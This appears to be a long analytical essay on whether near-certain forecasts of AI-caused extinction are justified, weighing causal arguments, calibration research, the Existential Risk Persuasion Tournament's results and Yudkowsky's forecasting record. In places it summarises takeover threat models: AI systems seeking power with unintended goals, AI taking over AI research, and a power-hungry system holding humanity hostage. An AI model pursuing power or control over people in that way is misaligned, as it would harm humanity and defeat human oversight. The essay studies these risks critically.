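In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), an opponent of his position raises a good objection to it. The opponent, Plato, argues that the dead must return to life because sleepers wake, and an invented character called Phaecrinon rejects the comparison. Phaecrinon points out that engineers can calculate how a bridge unlike any other will behave. Plato answers that people trust such calculations because engineers have made them successfully many times. On that view, whether to trust reasoning from causes still depends on its track record, so the reasoning isn't exempt.

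Phaecrinon never fully answers this. He says that if the record of engineers' calculations can limit where comparison applies, there may be other limits too, and that comparing wildly different things has a poor record. He concedes that engineers succeed because they understand their parts very precisely, and that a whole made of poorly understood parts is usually even less well understood. In AI, the relevant parts include the goals that training gives a system, and nobody understands those as precisely as engineers understand steel.

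Yudkowsky uses this ignorance to support his prediction. In his debate with Hanson, he described an "antiprediction", a statement that sounds bold but assumes very little. In his example, a man asked about a new lottery said his chances were fifty-fifty because he would either win or not. It takes no insight to tell him he won't win, since nearly every combination loses. If goals that would leave humans alive are as rare among possible goals as winning combinations are in a lottery, predicting extinction is equally safe.

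A lottery draws its numbers at random, but developers train an AI towards the behaviour they want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this training to evolution, which selected humans for having children and produced a species that invented condoms. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Bentham's Bulldog thinks the analogy works as an intuition pump but can't be decisive, because Yudkowsky and Soares mostly don't address the differences between evolution and training by reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison. He thinks that if careful people had bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, the results would quite likely have been good across the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might fail at abilities far beyond that range.

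Harms replies that trainers would have to prepare an AI for technologies nobody has invented yet, just as evolution would have had to prepare humans for condoms. All of these people reason about causes, but they reach different conclusions. Phaecrinon thinks such a dispute is at least about one thing and that observation can eventually settle it, whereas two people with rival reference classes can only repeat themselves. That is an advantage, but it doesn't help a reader decide whom to believe before the observations come in.

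Even Yudkowsky treats the probability of catastrophe as less certain than the melting of ice. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 percent sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment. But Harms reports that Yudkowsky avoids giving figures, partly because his overall estimates have been extremely unstable and he doesn't know how to calibrate them.

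### A mark that someone could recognize beforehand

Experts who turned out to be wrong usually had causal arguments too, and Tetlock's hedgehogs had whole theories. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion years old. He left out the heat produced by radioactive decay inside the Earth because nobody then knew about radioactive decay.

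An exemption for everyone with a causal argument would have covered Kelvin. The defenders need a way for people to tell, before the outcome is known, which arguments deserve near-certainty.

Yudkowsky has suggested tests to run on oneself. He asks whether he is worried about having to write an excuse if he turns out to be wrong, and how indignant he would be if events contradicted his argument. If he isn't worried, or would be very indignant, he asks what argument could justify such a strong feeling. The questions are sensible, but they start from how sure he feels, and calibration research is largely about people who felt sure, like the students in Konstanz.

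Agreement among informed critics is a better sign because it doesn't depend on the speaker's feelings. Such agreement can still be wrong. Ord and colleagues note that biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years. But physicists agree about ice, while the near-certain claim about AI has nowhere near that much agreement. AI researchers and people working on alignment typically give far lower estimates, and Yudkowsky himself rejects Yampolskiy's argument.

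Some of the critics have a stake in the answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book isn't filled with evidence for its title, run an AI company. They say the company's critics expect its work to destroy the world. A reader can reasonably give the three authors' criticism somewhat less weight. But a stake like this doesn't explain why people like Christiano, who work on preventing the same catastrophe, also disagree.

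Success on nearby predictions is another candidate. Hanson proposed something similar in December 2008. According to the summary by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, he advised against inventing concepts that apply only to distant things, and recommended making sure that the concepts you use are also useful for nearby ones. A theory of how minds pursue goals would pass this test if it had correctly predicted the behaviour of today's AI systems, especially where other theories predicted something else.

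Yudkowsky had wondered what the track record is when someone reasoning from causes disagrees with someone extending a trend, and he struggled to think of a historical case. Hanson later said he was quite skeptical of the weak inside view but would defer to systematic data on which style of analysis had been right. Neither had such data, and predictions about AI are the obvious place to collect it. A commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, says his dismissal of neural networks there has "aged poorly".

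An argument with few disputed steps would also deserve more trust. Kraus counts three unsettled questions in the title of his review. The estimate by Bentham's Bulldog gives an idea of how much can depend on such questions. He gives a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds a superintelligence, 70 percent that ordinary training would align it well enough, 70 percent that researchers would otherwise solve the problem in time, and 60 percent that a frightening incident would lead people to shut the technology down. With a chance of about 20 percent that the AI would be unable to win, the total is

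0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.026

or 2.6 percent. Harms objects to most of these figures. He also accuses the blogger of counting the same hope twice, because anyone considering whether researchers could solve the problem must already assume that ordinary training has failed, and can't then list more training among the solutions. Harms seems right about the double counting. But the two men discussed these steps directly, in good faith, and still disagree about most of them. Nobody has to go through five contested steps to agree that ice melts.

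### Would this rule out every new truth?

A defender can object that these marks demand too much. Every discovery starts as an argument, before critics agree with it and before there is a record to consult. Phaecrinon asks how anything can happen for the first time, and uses the Moon landing as an example. Very few arrangements of metal, tubes and fuel make a spacecraft that can land on the Moon, so the engineers must have known in advance that theirs was one of them. They had no record of earlier landings to defer to.

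The engineers had succeeded at related predictions, though. As Plato says in *The Outside View's Domain*, they assumed that each screw and part would behave as it always had, and they had good reason to. Although a first landing was new as a whole, they already knew most of what they needed to know about its parts.

Deferring to the record also does less harm than the objection suggests. Imagine 100 people who each have a new causal argument and are 99 percent confident in it, and suppose that 70 of them are right. A listener who can't tell which ones are right should give each claim 70 percent. That is too low for the claims that are true and too high for the rest, but no other single figure would be more accurate overall. Someone who gives a true new claim 70 percent can still act on it, publish it and look for the evidence that would justify near-certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares think that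 with superintelligence this evidence would arrive too late. That is a good reason to act at 70 percent, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate to 99.

Yudkowsky also complains that people appeal to the outside view to stop a conversation. Commenting on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson replied that some sorts of argument tend to be weak and deserve wariness, and that saying so is different from trying to end a discussion. A reader can give weight to the record and still consider the argument.

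### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues, who were then at Oxford, worked out how to combine an argument's conclusion with doubt about the argument. They were thinking about safety reports for particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. When such a report puts the risk at one in a billion, they argue, it really gives the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

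P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They add that doubt about an argument lowers extremely high estimates just as it raises extremely low ones.

Suppose a sound argument makes AI catastrophe 99 percent likely. A reader thinks the argument has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and would say 10 percent if it turned out to be worthless. For this reader the probability of catastrophe is

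0.99 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.812

or about 81 percent. To end up at 95 percent, the reader would need to be about 96 percent sure that the argument is sound.

The 10 percent is the fallback, the probability someone would give to the catastrophe without this argument. It usually isn't zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues mention a safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York that relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning, which is that observers always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. They corrected for this and still found the risk to be tiny.

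Small doubts about an argument matter much less when it supports a probability near 100 percent than when it supports one near zero. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even the lower figure is a million times larger than a claimed probability of one in a billion. But if the probability of catastrophe would still be 10 percent were the argument flawed, a 1 percent chance of a flaw only lowers an estimate of 99 percent to about 98. A critic of a near-certain estimate has to show that the chance of a flaw is many times larger than 1 percent.

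Ord and colleagues treat retractions as a lower limit on serious errors, so the true rate may well be higher. They distinguish flaws in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, and in the calculations. Kelvin's error was in the theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. As an example of calculation errors, Ord and colleagues cite hospitals, where 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve a wrong dose even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

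The argument about AI contains little arithmetic, so most of the doubt concerns theory and model. The theory says roughly that capable systems pursuing almost any goal will seek power. The model says that systems trained with present methods would become capable systems of that kind, with goals their makers didn't intend. A reader who is 90 percent sure of the theory, 90 percent sure of the model if the theory is right, and 99 percent sure that the conclusion follows gets

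0.90 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.80.

So the 80 percent in the earlier example doesn't require a low opinion of the argument.

### Can calibration data supply the missing number?

Calibration studies don't measure P(A) directly, because they count true conclusions and some of those come from bad arguments. But a hit rate h does imply a value for P(A) if we also assume a fallback f. With sound arguments giving 99 percent, the formula rearranges to

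P(A) = (h − f) / (0.99 − f).

Tetlock's experts were right about 73 percent of their sure things. A blind guess among three outcomes is right a third of the time, and with that as the fallback, about 60 percent of their arguments were sound. If the outcomes they favoured would have happened half the time anyway, the figure is 47 percent. Applying the 60 percent to the argument for AI catastrophe, again with a fallback of 10 percent, gives

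0.99 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.634

or 63 percent. This is better than applying the 73 percent directly. It carries over an estimate of how often confident experts reason badly, and leaves behind how common their favoured outcomes were, which has nothing to do with superintelligence. It still assumes that arguments about AI are about as reliable as arguments about politics.

A defender will say that Tetlock's experts never had to show their reasoning, whereas anyone can read and check Yudkowsky and Soares's. Checking does help. Suppose a reader starts with the 60 percent, would notice the flaw in 70 percent of flawed arguments, and never sees a flaw in a sound one. If this reader finds nothing wrong, the chance that the argument is sound rises to

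0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.83.

That brings the probability of catastrophe to 84 percent. To reach 95 percent, the reader would have to catch about 93 percent of flawed arguments.

If the reader never missed a flaw, P(A) would rise to 100 percent from any starting figure above zero, the record would be irrelevant, and the exemption would be correct. Other readers need to know how good they are at finding flaws in arguments about unfamiliar technology, and they can't learn that from the argument itself.

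Several checkers can do much better than one, provided they make different mistakes. Three people who each independently catch 70 percent of flawed arguments would together miss under 3 percent. If none of them found anything wrong, P(A) would be 98 percent. Agreement among informed critics is therefore strong evidence, and its absence is awkward for the defenders, since many people who have read the argument closely say they have found a flaw. If the argument is sound, a large number of them must be mistaken.

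### When the fallback is high

Defenders can accept the formula and dispute the 10 percent. Harms lists several ways humanity could lose everything even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about the goals AI systems will have. Someone could use an obedient superintelligence to make a biological weapon, and even Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk from misuse at 8 percent. One power-hungry system among many friendly ones could hold humanity hostage. People could also lose control gradually as AI systems outcompete them. Harms also includes dangers nobody has thought of yet.

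The table gives the probability of catastrophe for different fallbacks, when a sound argument gives 99 percent.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback 10% | Fallback 50% | Fallback 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 79% | 91% |
| 80% | 81% | 89% | 95% |
| 96% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

A reader who has a fallback of 80 percent and trusts the argument no more than the arguments of Tetlock's experts would still end up at 91 percent, just inside the near-certain range but short of 95. The fallback also matters for low estimates. If Bentham's Bulldog's reasoning has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and he would otherwise say 30 percent, his estimate should rise from 2.6 percent to about 8 percent.

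One legitimate way to raise the fallback is to have a second argument for the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. The analysis argues that any black holes would evaporate, that if they were stable they would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous, and that if they were also neutral they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already visibly destroyed dense stars. With two independent arguments for AI catastrophe, each 80 percent likely to be sound, the chance that at least one holds would be 96 percent, just enough to support a final estimate of 95 percent.

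The conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book needs all three of the premises that The Argument finds in it. Harms's other routes to catastrophe offer some backup, but how much depends on why the main argument fails. If it fails because training gives AI systems decent goals, misuse is still a danger, but if it fails because even a very intelligent system couldn't overpower humanity, the hostage-taker and the ruthless competitor become less frightening too. A single fallback estimate of 80 percent has to average over both kinds of failure. Anyone who holds it thinks catastrophe would remain very likely even if Yudkowsky and Soares's argument were worthless, and needs separate reasons for that, which may also be flawed.

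## The forecasting record on AI itself

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100. But some of the people who made such forecasts also predicted how AI would develop over the following few years, and many of those predictions can now be checked. If the people most worried about catastrophe had also predicted AI development most accurately, a reader who can't settle the argument about superintelligence would have a reason to favor their view.

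### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. They included 89 superforecasters, who had earned that title on short-range questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* (Hadshar and Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, explained their reasons in writing, and revised both in discussion with their teams. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

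The institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, because a prize for accuracy about 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer their predictions were to the actual answers those groups gave.

The table gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

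| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Human extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the tournament, the first outcome was called "catastrophe", but neither outcome covers a world in which AI has taken permanent control and most people are still alive. The figures are therefore not estimates of AI catastrophe in the full sense, and some participants might have given that a higher probability. Even so, the typical AI expert was nearly certain, at 97 percent, that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2100.

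The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. One commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which could have raised their estimates.

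The wording of a question can also change the answer. When the institute surveyed the public, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who stated it as a percentage. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter for a figure like 0.38 percent.

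People who were good at predicting others' forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth by this score (only five people) had a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. Reciprocal scoring measures how well people know a crowd's views, and it is unknown whether it also identifies people who are right about the distant future.

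According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an outside account, discussion was meant to bring the two groups' estimates together. When it didn't, the institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts, put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group changed its estimate much. Moving from the skeptics' estimate to the worried group's would take evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

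### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in September 2025 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which singles out four results in AI. Three are scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows how likely each group had thought these results were.

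| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. As a group, superforecasters were near-certain that three of the four events would not happen, giving each a probability below 10 percent, but all three happened. Superforecasters also gave lower estimates of catastrophe than the other group.

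How much this should raise a reader's opinion of the experts depends on how many separate surprises there were. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the ratio between the products of each group's four probabilities. But most or all of the results resulted from the rapid improvement of language models. Counted as a single surprise of average size, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

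Experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. These errors show that a specialist's confidence in a technology isn't always a sign of inside knowledge, but they don't discredit the experts who forecast AI, who were mostly different people.

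Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, which a no-change rule predicts correctly. The same rule would have missed all four AI results, so its good average score is little reason to trust it on AI.

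The correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks of catastrophe were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that the results so far provide limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe. But the accuracy scores covered every topic in the tournament, so they can't rule out a connection between worry about AI and skill at forecasting AI in particular.

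A connection would be hard to find because a result can favour one side only if the two sides made different predictions. A comment on the tournament's announcement quotes a finding that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These believers also overestimated other people's long-range estimates.

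Two explanations fit the tournament's pattern of agreement about the near future and disagreement about 2100, and its results can't separate them. Karger and colleagues, who include Tetlock, suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to get embarrassing feedback. The other explanation is more flattering. Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster from systems far more capable than today's, so someone who agrees with them has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the years before such systems exist. Both explanations could be true, since a person can believe a sound long-range theory for bad reasons.

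Participants who gave AI a high risk also tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and engineered or natural disease. If this pattern reflects a general feeling that the world is fragile, part of the disagreement about AI risk has little to do with AI itself. But some participants may have noticed a real weakness, such as poor international cooperation, that makes every danger worse.

### Errors about speed and errors about catastrophe

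The underestimates have continued since the tournament. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a panel of AI experts who answer questions repeatedly. In 2026, after reviewing recent benchmark results, the institute judged that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters who expect rapid change have made the opposite error. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years, with human extinction in one of its two endings. Graders who compared its early predictions with events found that progress had been slower than forecast. We can't infer from the slower pace which ending would follow if the later stages arrived.

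All of these errors are about how fast AI improves. They bear mainly on P(B), the notation used at the start for the probability that someone builds a superintelligence with something like present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about P(C | B), the probability of catastrophe if someone does. A person who learns that AI is improving faster than expected should raise P(B), at least for the near future, but a higher score on a mathematics test is little evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

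A follow-up survey shows how much the tournament's forecasts depended on the speed of AI progress. The institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world to a comparable degree. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. On these figures, a superforecaster who had wrongly predicted that AGI would not arrive would still be 99 percent sure that humanity would survive the century. The comparison is rough because the two questions defined extinction slightly differently and the second asked about human extinction from any cause.

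The estimates for 2200 are higher again, at 3 percent for superforecasters and 7 percent for experts, but all these estimates are far below 90 percent. Most of the gap between a typical superforecaster and someone like Yudkowsky must therefore come from what they think advanced AI would do, or from how far beyond AGI they expect AI to advance, since a system that can replace workers isn't necessarily a superintelligence.

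Speed does affect P(C | B) indirectly. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead of 2070, researchers have 40 fewer years to work out how to control it, and governments have less time to prepare. Someone who was badly wrong about what AI could do by 2025 might also be wrong about what a superintelligence could do to people. That is a fair reason to trust the superforecasters' very low estimates less. It is much weaker support for very high estimates, since the AI experts, whose benchmark forecasts were closer, put extinction at 3 percent.

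More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome far more likely. Either result will be stronger evidence about how fast AI advances than about whether humanity survives it.

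### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

The near-certain estimates come from a few individuals, and readers often want to know how those people's earlier forecasts turned out, though judging individuals makes it tempting to pick on one person's mistakes. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, takes the risk seriously, and his own estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

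He regards two of Yudkowsky's predictions as fairly clear misses. In 1999, at about age 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive by 2010, and he thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain. He hoped superintelligence would come first and prevent this. In 2001 he expected an AI built by his own small organization to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

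Garfinkel's other examples are more disputable. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team with little computing power making a few deep discoveries, then building an AI that rewrote its own code and quickly overtook the world. Progress since then has required huge amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the argument had suggested. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments available then had gaps too large to support that figure, but this is a criticism of Yudkowsky's reasoning and can't be checked against events.

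Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these examples and that a complete survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He defends the selection by saying that some people already think Yudkowsky's record is exceptional and know only his successes. That is a good reason to publish the misses, but we can't work out from them alone how often his predictions were right.

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky made the clearly wrong predictions when he was young and disowned his early work long ago. Garfinkel doesn't think age excuses the nanotechnology prediction, because few 20-year-olds decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then build an organization to deal with it. The belief also closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI. One defender gave Yudkowsky credit for acting on what he believed.

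A failed prediction stays on a forecaster's record even if he disowns it, though he would be less likely to repeat the mistake if he learned from it. Garfinkel found no place where Yudkowsky explained what his failed predictions had taught him about forecasting danger. Yudkowsky has mocked his teenage forecasts in an invented dialogue, where he says that almost nobody put probability ranges on predictions in 1999. That helps explain why he gave no range, but it does less to explain why he expected doom.

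Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected on more fundamental grounds. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided saying anything bold. He called a mixed record "the price of entry". He thought that deferring to someone like Yudkowsky is mainly useful for learning which ideas deserve attention, and that Yudkowsky saw the importance of AI risk long before most people did.

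Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative but said this doesn't make his probabilities reliable. The first person to take a theory seriously may be too attached to it, or may have believed it before the evidence justified it. Ngo agreed that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's near-certain estimates, because he too considers Yudkowsky systematically overconfident. He and Garfinkel disagree about how much influence Yudkowsky should have. Ngo would correct for the overconfidence and then give the corrected view considerable weight.

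Garfinkel had estimated a 50 percent chance that he would want to correct something in his post, and he later did. He wrote that he should have either dropped or properly argued for his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He admitted choosing the first examples that came to mind without telling readers he had done so. He also said he would clarify the point about a sudden leap in AI and might remove an example about arguments from decision theory that other researchers had defended. But he stood by his view that the record suggests "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions".

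Garfinkel had claimed to see the same error at every stage of Yudkowsky's career, but one reader pointed out that the two predictions that clearly failed both come from the same early stage, two years apart. Yudkowsky also described the 2001 prediction as a guess that depended on funding, and gave a range that ran to 2020. Only the nanotechnology prediction comes close to being a near-certain judgment that failed, and even there he was surer of the misuse than of the date.

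### Is there a record to score?

A month before Garfinkel's post, Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, complained that Yudkowsky talked like a proven forecaster without having made the forecasts to prove it. Jotto999 first wrote that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great record, but changed the word to "implied" after Kokotajlo objected that the quotations didn't support it.

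Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky by arguing that he understands AI better than most people who forecast it on Metaculus, the forecasting site. The defence doesn't support citing Yudkowsky's forecasting record in his favour, because Kokotajlo wrote that Yudkowsky barely has one and would have to be delusional to think it better than Metaculus's. The dispute was over Gato, a 2022 system that could play games and hold conversations. When it appeared, Metaculus forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI much earlier, and Yudkowsky criticized them for not having seen it coming. Kokotajlo agreed with the criticism, since Gato combined methods that researchers had already published.

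One of those forecasters explained why he had moved his date from 2034 to 2026. He had always thought such a system was possible but had doubted that anyone would bother to build one for that particular mix of tasks. His earlier forecast may therefore have looked slow for a reason that had little to do with how well he understood AI. Because he had written down a forecast with a date, he could say exactly which assumption had failed.

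Without such forecasts, people have tried to score the 2008 debate in hindsight, and the results are mixed for both men. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky did better on how soon AI would matter and on whether general methods would beat specialized ones. But he thinks the idea of a small group suddenly taking over the world looks even less likely now that AI projects cost billions. Zack Davis, another commenter, recalls Hanson's prediction, since refuted by language models, that AI would be able to use CYC, a hand-built database of facts, well before it could read ordinary human writing.

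Davis also warns against calling this exercise a track record. He says that explaining afterward why events fit your view better than someone else's is not much harder than defending the view in the first place. Christiano concluded that people who want later events to settle their disputes should make specific predictions.

### How many forecasts would be enough

Even a forecaster with an excellent record would struggle to prove that their near-certain judgments deserve a probability of 95 percent. Imagine that someone's near-certain forecasts really come true 95 percent of the time, and that the forecasts are independent. The chance that n in a row all succeed is 0.95ⁿ. To rule out a true hit rate of 95 percent or lower at the usual 5 percent level, that chance must fall below 5 percent:

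0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

A forecaster therefore needs 59 near-certain forecasts without a failure. The table gives the number needed for other hit rates, and for a forecaster who has failed once.

| True hit rate to rule out | Forecasts needed with no failures | Forecasts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or lower | 29 | 46 |
| 95% or lower | 59 | 93 |
| 99% or lower | 299 | 473 |

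A reader who already had good reasons to trust the forecaster would need fewer than 59 scored forecasts, but no one who gives a near-certain estimate of AI catastrophe has published anything close to that number at that level of confidence. The forecasts would also have to be independent, which makes the requirement harder to meet. Someone who predicted in 2022 that language models would pass 59 different exams, and was right every time, would have shown only that they were right about language models improving. The tournament's four AI results are not independent of one another either.

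A bad record can become apparent much sooner. If a forecaster's near-certain claims come true 95 percent of the time, the chance of three or more failures in ten independent claims is about 1 percent. But the ten must be chosen without knowing how they turned out. With the same hit rate, a person who has made 14 such claims is more likely than not to have failed at least once, so a critic who searches a long career for a failed prediction should expect to find one. The failed nanotechnology prediction is therefore some evidence against Yudkowsky's confidence, but it doesn't establish his hit rate.

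People with very low estimates need even longer track records. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was 0.38 percent, and ruling out a true rate that high or higher would take 787 independent forecasts of similar events, none of which happened. Either kind of record would also have to come from questions whose answers become known, such as those about benchmark scores and the price of hydrogen, which may have little bearing on superintelligence.
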